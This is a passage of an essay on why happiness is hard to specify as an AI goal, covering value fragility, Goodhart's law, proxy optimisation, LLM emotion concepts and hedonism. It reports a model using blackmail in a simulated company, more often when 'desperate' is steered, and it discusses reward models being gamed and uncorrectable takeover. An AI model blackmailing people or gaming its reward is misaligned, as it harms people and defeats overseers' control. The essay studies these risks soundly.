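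But this is only partly convincing as a reading of the 2008 essay. Yudkowsky wrote there that the real problem was communication, and that no training data given to a machine in its "childhood" could fully convey a category such as "good". If the machine can learn such categories well while its developers can still change its goals, communication is easier than he suggested. A defender can still say that the machine's understanding will fail in strange cases, or will become good enough only once the machine is too powerful to correct. These are reasonable worries, but they differ from the claim that the machine would understand perfectly and not care.

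It is also unclear how a developer would turn that understanding into a goal. One way would be to describe possible outcomes to a language model, ask how happy the people in them are, and reward a second machine for high ratings. The second machine would learn to produce whatever the language model rated highly. The language model would play the same role as Hibbard's observers, and its mistakes would become part of the target. If it rated cheerful descriptions too highly, the second machine could get more reward by changing the descriptions than by helping anybody.

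### Emotion concepts inside a model

Researchers can now look for the concept of happiness inside a language model, as neuroscientists look for pleasure in the brain. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues looked for it in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories about each. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories about happiness, averaged it, and subtracted the average for all the emotions. This left a pattern characteristic of "happy".

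The pattern responded to more than the word itself. It became active when a user said her daughter had taken her first steps, without any mention of happiness. When a user claimed to feel great after taking Tylenol, changing one digit to make the dose dangerous strengthened the pattern for "terrified", though a simple detector of cheerful language would have missed the danger.

The differences between the 171 patterns also resembled the way psychologists arrange human emotions. The patterns varied most along a dimension that ran roughly from unpleasant to pleasant. For the 45 emotions that also appeared in a study of human ratings, the correlation between this dimension and people's ratings of pleasantness was 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. Another dimension had a correlation of 0.66 with ratings of arousal.

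The model learned from human writing, so it could have picked up our way of organising emotions rather than discovering it independently. The fact that such a different kind of learner has found something like valence is therefore limited evidence that happiness is a natural category. Sofroniew and colleagues didn't find the result very surprising, and thought a much simpler analysis of the words might show the same thing. A learner that had never been exposed to human language would be a better test.

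The patterns also affected the model's choices. The researchers asked it to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, then converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. When the researchers strengthened the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity, the activity's score rose by 212 points on average. Under the usual Elo formula, a rise of that size means that an activity previously chosen half the time over an alternative would be chosen about 77 per cent of the time. Strengthening the "hostile" pattern lowered scores by 303 points.

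These concepts can have more worrying effects. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) reports another Anthropic experiment, set in an imaginary company, in which the model used blackmail in 22 per cent of trials. The rate rose to 72 per cent when researchers strengthened "desperate" and weakened "calm", and fell to zero when they did the opposite.

So the model's emotion concepts guide its choices as well as its descriptions of people. But this doesn't show that its goal is to make people happy. The experimenters could make an activity more attractive to the model by adding "blissful" to its internal activations, whether or not the activity would please anyone.

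The experiments also don't show that the model is happy. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same patterns represented the emotions of the user, the assistant and characters in stories, depending on whose emotion mattered to the next few words. They found no lasting activity that corresponded to a mood of the assistant's own. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly treats the results as evidence of emotion concepts, not of complete artificial emotions. In the same way, a novelist's idea of her heroine's joy can shape a whole chapter even if the novelist is miserable while writing it.

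### How well models judge people's lives

A model that understands happiness should be able to estimate how well real people are doing. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave four models facts about 64,000 people in 64 countries, such as their income, health and marital status. The models had to predict how satisfied each person had said they were with their life on a scale from 1 to 10. Their predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for a standard statistical method that fits a weight to each fact using other people's answers.

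The models exaggerated some popular beliefs about what makes a good life. Three of the four gave education a large effect, although it makes little difference once income and similar facts are taken into account. All four gave too little weight to people's sense of freedom. They also missed most of the differences between countries. After adjustment for personal circumstances, actual satisfaction in other countries ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above, but the models placed nearly all of them within half a point of it. Mexicans were much more satisfied than the models predicted, and Ethiopians much less.

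Pataranutaporn and colleagues thought the models were relying on similarities between words instead of understanding. To test this, they showed the models made-up research that linked some fictional things, such as "listening to unicorn voices", to higher life satisfaction and others, such as "having a dinosaur companion", to lower. They then asked about phrases whose meanings fell between the two. In three models, the predictions changed smoothly as the meaning moved from one to the other. This is weak evidence that the models lack understanding, because the questions had no right answer. A person who had read the same research might also guess that something in between would have a middling effect.

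These were fairly small models, but newer ones have a related problem. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, gave six newer models the profiles of 93,901 people in 66 countries. All six correctly predicted that people with higher incomes would be more satisfied. In the survey, satisfaction was 0.22 points higher for each step up a ten-step income ladder, compared with 0.24 to 0.28 points in the models' predictions. But the predictions varied much less than people's real answers. Among people on the same step, the standard deviation (a measure of spread) was 2.17 points on average in the survey, and only 0.86 to 1.64 in the predictions.

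Predictions that vary less than people's answers aren't necessarily wrong. Two women with the same age, job, income and health may answer 4 and 9, and a forecaster who knows nothing else about them should give both the same number. If a profile explains a quarter of the variance in people's answers, even the best predictions will have only half the standard deviation of the answers, because √0.25 = 0.5. The narrow spread is a serious fault only when someone uses the predictions in place of a survey, for example to estimate how many people are desperately unhappy.

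The models did better at identifying where satisfaction varied most. In the survey, the spread on the lowest income step was about 45 per cent above the average for all ten steps. For Claude Sonnet 5, it was 58 per cent above the model's own, much smaller average. Powdthavee then gave the model 2,000 profiles that left out income. The pattern hardly changed, so the model must have been able to reproduce it from other details such as education and work. It seems to have learned a good deal about how people's circumstances go together, but perhaps little about why some poor people are content and others aren't.

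High accuracy can hide this weakness. *Predicting life satisfaction using machine learning and explainable AI* (2025) reports a program that classified people's life satisfaction correctly 93.8 per cent of the time, but its macro F1 score was only 73 per cent. This measure gives the satisfied and the dissatisfied equal weight, even when few people are dissatisfied. If 90 people in 100 are satisfied, a program that labels everyone satisfied will be right 90 per cent of the time but have a macro F1 score of about 47 per cent, because it never identifies a dissatisfied person. Pataranutaporn and colleagues likewise found the largest errors among people who rated their lives at four or below, the people Hibbard most wanted his machines to help.

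## What a near miss costs

The mistakes language models make when estimating people's life satisfaction may not matter much in a rough survey. They could matter far more if a machine's goal were to maximize the estimates, because it might find the largest increases where the estimates were wrong.

In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky imagines an exact specification of "worthwhile happiness" that takes up 1,000 bytes, or about 170 words of English. He claims that the value a machine produces by following the specification falls off rapidly as it mutates. A machine with only 950 of the bytes might produce none of the value, rather than 95 per cent of it.

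He is thinking mainly of mistakes that remove a whole feature. In 2009 he gave three examples:

- Boredom: a mind that lacked only the human dislike of repetition might replay one excellent experience until the end of time.
- Contact with reality: a mind might spend its time feeling that it had made an important discovery or helped a friend, without having done either.
- Consciousness: a machine might go on making real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky wasn't sure that this is possible.

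*In Praise of Boredom* puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a list of things whose loss would remove most of the future's expected value. Boredom is harder to specify than it sounds, because people don't want to get bored with breathing.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) compares a goal that is 90 per cent right to a phone number with nine of its ten digits correct. Dialling that number doesn't reach someone who is 90 per cent similar to the right person. But some descriptions remain usable when part of them is missing. A photograph without a tenth of its pixels still shows whose face it is, and the comparison gives no reason to think that a description of happiness is more like the phone number.

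Someone who values only hedonic tone would not mind repetition or illusion, as long as they felt good. For her, only the missing consciousness would be a disaster. But she still has to measure hedonic tone, and her measure may be slightly wrong.

### Four kinds of small error

Suppose first that value falls smoothly on either side of a peak. A nurse wants to keep a ward at the temperature her patients find most comfortable. If *x* is the distance from that temperature, in a suitable unit, the true value might be −*x*², which is highest when *x* = 0. Her thermometer is slightly off, so she maximises −(*x* − 0.1)² instead and sets *x* to 0.1. This lowers the true value by only 0.01. An error of 0.2 would lower it by 0.04. The loss is the square of the error, so small errors make very little difference.

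*Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research note, accepts that small changes usually have small effects on functions like this one, but adds that putting a minus sign in front of a specification changes only about one bit and produces the worst possible outcome. With its sign reversed, the nurse's thermostat would maximise *x*² and make the ward as hot or as cold as the equipment allowed. Small losses can also accumulate. If the patients' comfort depended on a thousand settings and each was off by 0.1, the total loss would be 1,000 × 0.1² = 10.

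A second kind of error is to leave something out. Suppose a good life has ten features, such as health, friendship and interesting work, and each gets a score between 0 and 1. If value is the average of the ten scores, a machine that ignores friendship and lets it fall to 0 loses a tenth of the value. If value is the product of the scores, the machine loses everything, because the product is then 0. Mild neglect of every feature also lowers the product more than the average. If all ten features score 0.9, their average is 0.9 but their product is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

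Friendship would fall to 0 even if the machine only ignored it, because features compete for time and resources. The machine could use an hour that someone spends with friends for something its measure counts, and if it searched hard enough, it would take every such hour. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who found conditions under which every proxy that leaves out one attribute is catastrophic. The 2026 paper uses a similar model and finds a condition under which some proxies are catastrophic even though they depend on every attribute.

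Suppose, for example, that a machine divides ten hours between pleasure, *p*, and friendship, *f*, and the true value is *p* × *f*. The best division is five hours each, which gives 25. But the machine maximises a proxy, 0.51*p* + 0.49*f*. The proxy includes both features and weights them almost equally, but an hour of pleasure always adds slightly more than an hour of friendship. The machine therefore spends all ten hours on pleasure, and the true value is 10 × 0 = 0.

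A different proxy, *p*^1.1 × *f*^0.9, weights the features less accurately. Yet a machine that maximised it would choose 5.5 hours of pleasure and 4.5 of friendship, for a true value of 24.75, or 99 per cent of the best. Knowing how the features combine can matter more than knowing exactly how much each one counts. This is a warning for governments that add up life satisfaction and good moods, because a sum always lets more of one make up for less of the other.

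A measure can also contain random errors. Suppose a machine chooses from a million options, each with a true value *V* and an error *X*, and can use only the score *V* + *X*. Suppose too that *V* and *X* are independent and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best option then has a true value of about 4.9 on average.

The best-scoring option scores about 6.9, because the standard deviation of the sum is √2 and 4.9 × √2 ≈ 6.9. Value and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of this score, and the machine gets a true value of about 3.4. That is nearly a third less than it could have had, but far more than a random choice would give. Searching further also helps, since with only a thousand options the chosen option's true value would average about 2.3.

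The result changes if very large errors are more common. Suppose one option in ten has an error above 10, one in a hundred has an error above 100, and so on, up to one in a million with an error above a million. The largest error among a million options will typically be around a million, and the next largest around half of that. True values still lie roughly between −5 and 5, so the option with the largest error almost always wins. Its expected true value is about 0, the same as that of an option chosen at random.

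Mathematicians call such errors heavy-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves the general result for a slightly narrower class, in which an enormous sum of two errors nearly always contains one enormous error. The result holds if the error is independent of the true value, and the true value has a finite average and a sufficiently lighter tail than the error. As the minimum score rises without limit, the expected true value of the options above it then falls back to the average for all options.

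If the value and the error both follow bell curves, by contrast, a very high score most likely comes from both being fairly high. A score of 6.9 is over a hundred thousand times more likely to come from a value and an error of about 3.4 each than from a value of 0 and an error of 6.9.

### What decides the cost

Random errors lead to one form of Goodhart's law, which takes its name from the British economist Charles Goodhart. Its usual wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind it, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had described the year before:

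- Regressional: the measure is imperfectly related to the goal, so the best scorers are partly lucky. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get some tall people who can't play.
- Extremal: the relation changes outside the familiar range. People who sleep eight hours may feel better than people who sleep six, but this doesn't mean that they would feel better still after sixteen.
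- Causal: the measure accompanies the goal without producing it. A man who hums in the shower is probably in a good mood, but paying him to hum won't cheer him up.
- Adversarial: somebody manipulates the measure. A landlord whose bonus depends on his tenants' happiness might threaten those who complain.

*Embedded Agency* treats the regressional form as the easiest to beat, at least in principle, because someone who knows how large the errors usually are can allow for them. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because they may appear suddenly, and only when the system becomes more capable.

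El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also describes a benign case, in which the goal has a heavier tail than the error. The most extreme scores then come mainly from options that really are extremely good, so optimisation stays useful. In the worst case, the expected value of the goal falls without limit.

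These results would have little practical use if they required the error to be independent of the goal, because in real life it often isn't. A miserable person, for example, may have more reason than a contented one to lie about how he feels. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption of independence. They found that doing so doesn't change the kind of effect when both the goal and the error have light tails. They also give an example, with a heavy-tailed error and a goal that isn't heavy-tailed, in which too much optimisation becomes harmful.

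To estimate the harm from a near miss, we would want to know how the parts of happiness combine, how far the search will go, and how large the measure's rarest errors are. Rare errors are very hard to study. If a researcher tests a measure on a thousand people and finds no serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). At that rate, a machine that searched a million similar options might come across 3,000 failures, and it would favour any that the measure scored too highly.

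Some experimental evidence suggests that too much optimisation can do harm. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2023) used a large program in place of human judgement, trained smaller programs to imitate its ratings of text, and then searched for text that the smaller programs rated highly. As the search went on, the smaller programs' ratings kept rising, but the large program's ratings rose at first and later fell. This supports the general worry about proxies, though it doesn't show how quickly a measure of happiness would fail.

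### How three measures of happiness would fail

The most obvious measure of happiness is what people say. A city might promise to raise its residents' average answer to "How happy are you, from 0 to 10?" At first it might treat more people for depression and reroute lorries away from bedrooms. But if the mayor's job depended on the number, her staff would soon find easier methods, such as interviewing people on sunny Saturdays, hinting that low answers would cost the district money, or encouraging unhappy people to move away. Because the scale stops at 10, a resident who is delighted with her life could score no higher than one who has learned to say 10.

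An outsider could detect this by asking a sample of residents in private. She could also check whether people who give their homes low scores are still more likely to move, as Kaiser and Oswald found. If the average score rose from 6 to 8 but people moved out just as often as before, the scores would probably no longer mean what they used to.

A dopamine measure would fail sooner, because dopamine has more to do with wanting than with liking. Suppose a headset tracked dopamine and chose whichever games and videos raised it most. It might end up with something like a slot machine, with unpredictable rewards and no natural place to stop. Users would spend more and more time with it, which the manufacturer could easily mistake for success. This is a causal failure, so it doesn't require an especially powerful search. Researchers could detect it by interrupting people at random moments and asking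 separately how much they were enjoying themselves and how much they wanted to go on.

A brain signature of pleasure, such as the one Kragel and his colleagues found, is a better target. It might work well for food, music and jokes but still fail when someone tried to maximize it. Suppose a signature multiplies the activity in three places by weights of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, then adds the results. Someone enjoying a meal might have activity of 2, 1 and 1, for a score of 1.0 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1. Activity of 20, 0 and 0 would score 10, though no healthy brain may ever have been in that state. It could be bliss, a seizure or nothing at all, and the scans used to find the signature wouldn't show which.

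The person should be able to say which it was, unless the treatment had affected her ability to report. It would also help to have a second signature that other researchers had developed from different people and different pleasures. The two signatures would agree about meals and jokes. If one rose to 10 and the other hardly moved, the researchers would know that neither could be trusted in that range, and they should stop until they understood why the two disagreed.

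But correcting one failure may only lead to the next. Yudkowsky imagines somebody explaining worthwhile happiness to a machine, which first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and later a person in a perfect simulation. The explainer then has to say why friends should be real and what makes a friendship good. Each answer contains something the machine couldn't have worked out from the earlier ones.

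The example is persuasive about worthwhile happiness, which includes much of what people value. It is less persuasive about hedonic tone, because someone who wanted only pleasure might be satisfied with the wire.

### Which errors are typical

In 2019 the researcher Katja Grace questioned whether realistic mistakes would be as bad as the ones in Yudkowsky's examples. In those examples, someone writes a description of value and leaves out an entire feature, which she compares to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A program that learns from thousands of faces may produce faces that look slightly wrong, but they nearly always have noses. She expected a program that learned from many examples of flourishing people to come much closer to the truth than a written description would. Current language models support her view, since they rarely omit the fact that happiness requires somebody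 to feel it.

Drawing a typical face is easier than finding the highest-scoring one, though. A program can classify nearly every photograph correctly and still give its highest score to a pattern no human would recognise as a face, because a powerful search includes images unlike any the program learned from. Researchers have produced many such images. Grace's point therefore applies well to a machine that imitates the good lives it has seen, but is much less reassuring about one that maximises a learned score.

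Grace also thought that a slightly wrong machine might do limited harm if people could keep correcting it. She compared this to a race between the machine gaining influence and people noticing and repairing its faults. Companies and governments already pursue goals that differ from most people's, and laws and public pressure often restrain them. She accepted that a machine that took over the world suddenly would be a much bigger problem, because nobody would have time to correct it.

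The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism*, asks what the fragility argument implies about people. In his rough reconstruction, two similar goals usually lead to similar actions when there are few to choose from. An extreme search covers a much larger range of actions, and those that serve one goal may no longer serve the other. The best outcome for one goal could then be no better for the other than a random outcome. He stresses that someone still has to explain when and why the two goals diverge.

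This argument applies to people as well as machines. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with wonderful experiences in a simulation. By this argument, people who disagree about this might be as dangerous to each other as an AI that wants only paperclips. Even classical utilitarians could disagree about which kind of hedonium (another name for utilitronium) should fill the universe. One group might want "hedonium-1" and another "hedonium-2", and each would regard the other's universe as worthless. Taken to its extreme, the argument implies that a person shouldn't trust even her own future self, since falling in love or reading a book might change her values slightly.

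Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and thinks that many people would produce a far better future than a paperclip maximiser would. But he points out that nobody has shown that humans' similar brains and upbringings make their values differ only in harmless ways, and that people's agreement in ordinary life is weak evidence for this. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco area that share a stretch of track before going to opposite ends of the map. On nearly all the theories, stealing from the poor is wrong, and people who have only faced cases like this may not realise that their theories diverge in others.

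The objection shows that "slightly different" is too vague to support the strong conclusion that value is fragile. It doesn't refute that conclusion, because people's values could really be that far apart. But hedonium-1 and hedonium-2 might both be near the top of the same smooth peak, in which case each group would find the other's universe nearly as good as its own. This is more likely if hedonic tone is a single real quantity. The two groups could then also correct their descriptions by comparing them with the state itself, as chemists did with water. If each group had defined pleasure by its own list of features, they would have nothing to check the lists against.

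Jessica Taylor's criticism concerns boredom, which she thinks people have because exploring is useful. If she is right that almost any capable mind would explore and build an accurate picture of the world, a machine will have curiosity and contact with reality without anyone specifying them. She claims that a paperclip maximiser's universe might well contain more of value than human history has so far, but not that it would be nearly as good as one designed for humans.

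Yudkowsky answered in 2009 that useful exploration runs out. Suppose a mind has a million days and each experience takes one day. It might try a thousand experiences and then repeat the best one for the remaining 999,000 days, exploring for only 0.1 per cent of its life. Exploration would remain useful for longer if rivals kept changing the environment, but a single machine that controlled everything would have no rivals.

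Taylor's point also helps less with happiness than with knowledge. A machine maximising human pleasure might become very curious about neuroscience while the people in its care relived the same afternoon forever. Its curiosity would not give them variety unless variety increased the measure of pleasure.

### Falling short of the best possible future

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) extend the idea to the future as a whole. They define a "mostly-great" future as one with at least half the value of the best that humanity could realistically achieve. They think humanity is unlikely to reach such a future if nobody makes a serious effort to find out what is best, even if everyone is rich and free and gets most of what they want for themselves.

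They argue that hedonists, people who think well-being is getting what you want, and people who think it includes goods such as friendship and knowledge now give fairly similar advice about how to help someone. With much more advanced technology, their advice could differ greatly. A future full of "happiness machines" in constant bliss might be nearly perfect for a hedonist and nearly worthless to someone who cares about friendship. The hedonist might in turn see a future of rich, varied human lives as an enormous waste. No cautious choice would satisfy both, since each would consider the other's preferred future a disaster.

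They also offer a model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, each factor averages 0.5, but the average value of the future is only 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile has a value of about 0.034, which is only about 7 per cent of the 0.48 reached at the 99.9th percentile.

Moorhouse and MacAskill support the model with a comparison to individual lives. Someone with good health, close friends and plenty of money but severe depression might have an overall well-being closer to an average person's than to the luckiest person's. This seems right, but it supports only a moderate version of the model. Marta's arthritis makes her life harder without destroying the value of her friendships or her teaching. If beauty were one of the factors, a strict product would also imply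 that a happy person with no sense of beauty has a worthless life.

They also measure value against the best that humanity could achieve. They describe a future in which a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy and free lives, with very little suffering among animals. If every galaxy counts equally, this future could have only a tiny fraction of the possible value, because most of the universe would be empty. But the people in it would be no less happy for that. Grace similarly observes that machines with slightly wrong values might create a utopia that is merely not the best one imaginable. Someone who wants to make people happy could reasonably be delighted with either future.

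One of their reasons for pessimism also gives some hope to someone searching with an imperfect measure. They think the best experiences may be far better than nearly all others, and they cite a survey in which more than half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. People may remember such things badly. But if the value of experiences has a heavier tail than the errors in measuring it, *Take Goodhart Seriously* implies that a strong search would mostly find experiences that really are extraordinary. A very good future would then be easier to reach by searching for it than by luck.

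### Aiming at an uncertain target

If we don't know how bad the rare errors are, we can try to avoid relying on the highest score, for example by adjusting each option's score for the size of its error. Suppose true values follow a standard bell curve, and a familiar treatment scores 3 with an error whose standard deviation is 0.5. The best estimate of its true value is 3/(1 + 0.5²) = 2.4. A new treatment scores 4, but its error has a standard deviation of 1, so the estimate is 4/(1 + 1²) = 2, and the familiar treatment is the better choice. The adjustment doesn't change the winner when every option has the same kind of error, and *Embedded Agency* warns that the calculation is often impossible in practice.

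Another way is to choose at random from the best options instead of always taking the top one. Suppose a clinic has a list of 1,000 treatments that its doctors trust. One is disastrous, unknown to the doctors, and gets the highest score for happiness. If the clinic always chooses the highest score, every patient gets that treatment. If it chooses at random from the top hundred, each patient's risk falls to 1 in 100. In general, a random choice from the top fraction *q* of a list makes a disaster at most 1/*q* times as likely as a random choice from the whole list. This method, called quantilisation, works without anyone knowing which treatment is dangerous, but the list has to be safe enough to start with.

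The clinic gives up some expected value for this safety. If value and error both follow standard bell curves, the average treatment in the top hundred has a true value of about 1.2, compared with about 2.3 for the one with the highest score. That is a lot to give up when errors are small and well understood, but the loss seems worth accepting when a new measure of happiness might contain errors that nobody has seen.

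Other limits on optimisation may not work as well. *Catastrophic Goodhart* examines a common way of training language models, in which the model is rewarded for high ratings and penalised for its average departure from its original behaviour, measured by KL divergence. Suppose the ratings overvalue one peculiar answer by a million points, and training raises the probability of that answer from one in a million to one in a thousand. The average rating rises by about 1,000 points, while the penalty is less than 0.01. The model still gives its usual answers nearly all the time, so it is no more helpful than before, despite the much higher rating.

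Keeping several definitions of happiness is another possibility. Imagine that Marta's friends are deciding how to help her and rate three options from 0 to 10 by different definitions. The scores are invented:

| Option | Balance of pleasure | Emotional condition | Life satisfaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep her permanently drugged | 10 | 6 | 1 | 17 |
| Erase her memory of wanting to be a soloist | 4 | 8 | 10 | 22 |
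| Treat her hands and help her to arrange a concert | 7 | 8 | 6 | 21 |

Adding the scores favours erasing her memory, but only if all three definitions have equal weight. If her friends count pleasure double, the totals become 27 for drugging her, 26 for erasing her memory and 28 for treating her hands, so treating her hands scores highest. If they count it three times, the totals are 37, 30 and 35, and they should drug her. Moorhouse and MacAskill have the same difficulty when they combine moral theories. Several apparently reasonable ways of putting the theories on one scale lead to different choices between a safe option and a risky one.

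Her friends could instead choose the option whose lowest score is highest. The lowest scores are 1, 4 and 6, so they would treat her hands. This rule suits a near miss, because an option that scores well through a fault in one definition will often score badly on another. The choice still depends on the scales, and the rule could lead people to reject a great improvement because of one doubtful definition. It also fails if all the definitions leave out the same thing. For example, none of the three scores would fall if the hall were full of actors who only pretended to enjoy her playing.

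MIRI favours a more ambitious approach, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity. A machine's designers would ask it to work out what people would want if they knew more and understood their own thinking better, instead of giving it a definition of happiness. The designers' small mistakes about happiness might then matter much less, because the machine would correct them. But the designers would have to say whose wishes count and how to improve those wishes, and a small mistake in these instructions could be harmful too. Carlsmith also doubts that reflection would lead everyone to want the same things.

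The least ambitious remedy is to make a small change, look for the warning signs, and go further only if people are glad of the change. But the change may affect their judgement. A patient who has become blissfully indifferent to her children might sincerely say she has never been better. Before treatment, her doctors could ask her which changes would make her want to stop. They could then stop if those changes appeared, even if she begged them to carry on.

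## Whether an exact hit would be enough

The patient who begs her doctors to carry on could be right. If they had measured her happiness without error, and the treatment had made her as happy as a person can be, they would need a reason other than her happiness to stop. They might say that she used to love her children, and that this mattered apart from any pleasure it gave. Happiness would then be a proxy for what people want, much as marks are for education, and a perfect method of raising it could still miss part of what they want.

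Someone who thinks she has lost nothing important is probably a hedonist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* distinguishes prudential hedonism, the view that only pleasure makes a life better for the person living it, from value hedonism, the view that only pleasure is valuable in itself. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades has not improved his own life, but a prudential hedonist can still think his courage was valuable in itself. Anyone who wants to justify maximising pleasure and ignoring everything else needs value hedonism.

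### Two ways to argue that pleasure is the only good

The philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette argues in *The Feeling of Value* (2016) that pleasure is good by definition, and that people observe its goodness whenever they feel it. She imagines a scientist listing every quality that human experience can have. He records the colours, sounds and smells, but two qualities remain that he can describe only by calling one good and the other bad. Rawlette thinks people get their whole idea of intrinsic value from these two qualities. A being that had never felt pleasure or pain might pursue some things and avoid others, but it wouldn't understand what it means for something to be worth pursuing.

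This kind of definition explains a word with a sample, as a paint chart explains "magnolia" with a patch of the colour. In 1903 G. E. Moore objected to definitions of goodness. "Is pleasure pleasant?" is a silly question, but "Is pleasure good?" seems to be a real one, so "pleasant" and "good" apparently differ in meaning.

Rawlette replies that the question seems real only because "good" has several senses. A torturer's enjoyment comes from a dreadful character trait and will probably lead to more suffering, so it isn't good all things considered. But she accepts that the feeling by itself is as good as the equal pleasure of someone nursing an injured bird. She thinks that if a man sincerely claimed pleasant feelings were intrinsically bad in every way, we would suspect he meant something else by "pleasant".

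She also has to explain why so many people think honesty or freedom is good in itself. As Carlsmith reconstructs her answer, they are making the same kind of mistake as someone who thinks the redness we experience is on the surface of the tomato. He finds this a strange mistake to attribute to people, since a promise doesn't look or feel like a hot bath.

The philosopher Neil Sinhababu, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* (2023), relies less on the meaning of "good". His Reliability Argument concerns how people form beliefs. If a method has produced 1,000 beliefs and 954 of them are true, we should give its next belief a 95.4 per cent chance of being true, unless we know something more about that belief. He thinks that examining one's own experience is a reliable method. People use it to form the correct belief that the sounds they hear have volume, and they also use it to form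 the belief that pleasure is good. He trusts it about pleasure as Galileo trusted his telescope about Jupiter's moons, after it had proved accurate about distant things on Earth.

Sinhababu thinks other methods of forming moral beliefs are much less reliable. Many societies have thought it right to exterminate their neighbours and others have thought it wrong, so many people must have been mistaken. Evolution also shaped moral beliefs to help people survive and reproduce, and it would be a coincidence if the beliefs that helped were also true. He concludes that pleasure is probably the only good thing. It is then simpler to suppose that goodness and pleasure are identical, just as chemists concluded that water is H₂O without testing every drop.

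The point about evolution could also count against the belief that pleasure is good. Animals that found food and sex worth pursuing would have left more offspring whether or not pleasure was good. Sinhababu answers that introspection has already proved reliable on other subjects. But that helps only if "pleasure is good" is the same sort of belief as "sounds have volume".

His Universality Argument begins with the idea that moral truth must be the same for every possible being:

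1. To call something good is to say that it should please every being capable of moral feelings.
2. A feeling is as it should be when it is accurate, just as people should see a triangle as a triangle.
3. The only thing that pleasure can represent accurately for every such being is pleasure.
4. So goodness is pleasure.

The third step needs the most explanation. Pleasure can't simply represent its causes, because different things please different people. Sinhababu instead applies to feelings the standard we use for quotations, which are accurate when they are the same as the original words. When a woman hopes her sister will enjoy a holiday, the pleasure in her hope matches the pleasure she hopes her sister will feel.

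Sameness is only one kind of accuracy. A thermometer can be accurate without resembling the air, and a pain in the foot can correctly indicate a splinter although the splinter isn't in pain. Sinhababu prefers sameness because it gives every possible being the same standard. Someone who doubts that a universal standard exists has little reason to share this preference.

If either argument worked, we would have a target without having to define it in words. On Rawlette's view, a woman who notices how her hot bath feels already knows what goodness is, and scientists only have to learn how to produce more of it. On Sinhababu's view, she can identify the good by introspection and leave its physical nature to research, much as people could identify water before they knew its chemical makeup. Pointing to the bath alone could at best identify which state she meant, but if either argument worked,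 she would also know that she had left nothing out.

### The experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick described a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes his 1989 version, in which a user can seem to write a great poem, bring about world peace, or love someone and be loved in return. She stays in the machine for the rest of her life and forgets that she entered it. Friendly beings from another galaxy offer the same machines to everyone else, so she doesn't need to stay out to help others.

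Most people say they would refuse to plug into a machine that simulated a happy life. If only the felt quality of experience mattered to how well their lives went, refusing would be a mistake, so many philosophers concluded that contact with reality matters too. The conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because most people could be wrong about what is good for them. The argument depends on there being no better explanation for their refusal.

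Dan Weijers looked for other explanations in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). When he gave students Nozick's original story, 66 of 79 chose reality. But about a third of those who did seemed to reject part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Some said they had responsibilities to other people, which is a good reason to stay out but doesn't show what would be best for themselves. Philosophers are apparently no better at accepting the story as written. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality misread the story in ways like these, compared with 39 per cent of the other people who chose it.

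Felipe De Brigard tested whether people were simply attached to the lives they already had. In a 2010 paper, he reversed the experience machine story. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. De Brigard gave three versions to 24 students each. Only three of the students who were told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison chose to leave the machine. About half chose to leave in each of the other two groups, one of which was told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco and the other nothing about their real lives.

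The encyclopedia reports only the prison version of the reversed story, in which 13 per cent chose reality. Few people would choose prison whatever they thought about reality, so the other two versions are better evidence. If people cared about reality as much as their answers to Nozick suggest, many more than half should have wanted to leave. De Brigard attributed the difference to status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for things as they are. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) also mentions risk aversion and points out that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

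But a preference for one's present life isn't always a bias. A man who learns that his life is simulated may still want to go home to his wife of twenty years, even if he expects to be happier in a real life in Monaco. He would be choosing his marriage over both reality and pleasure. The reversed story therefore weakens Nozick's argument without giving hedonists much support.

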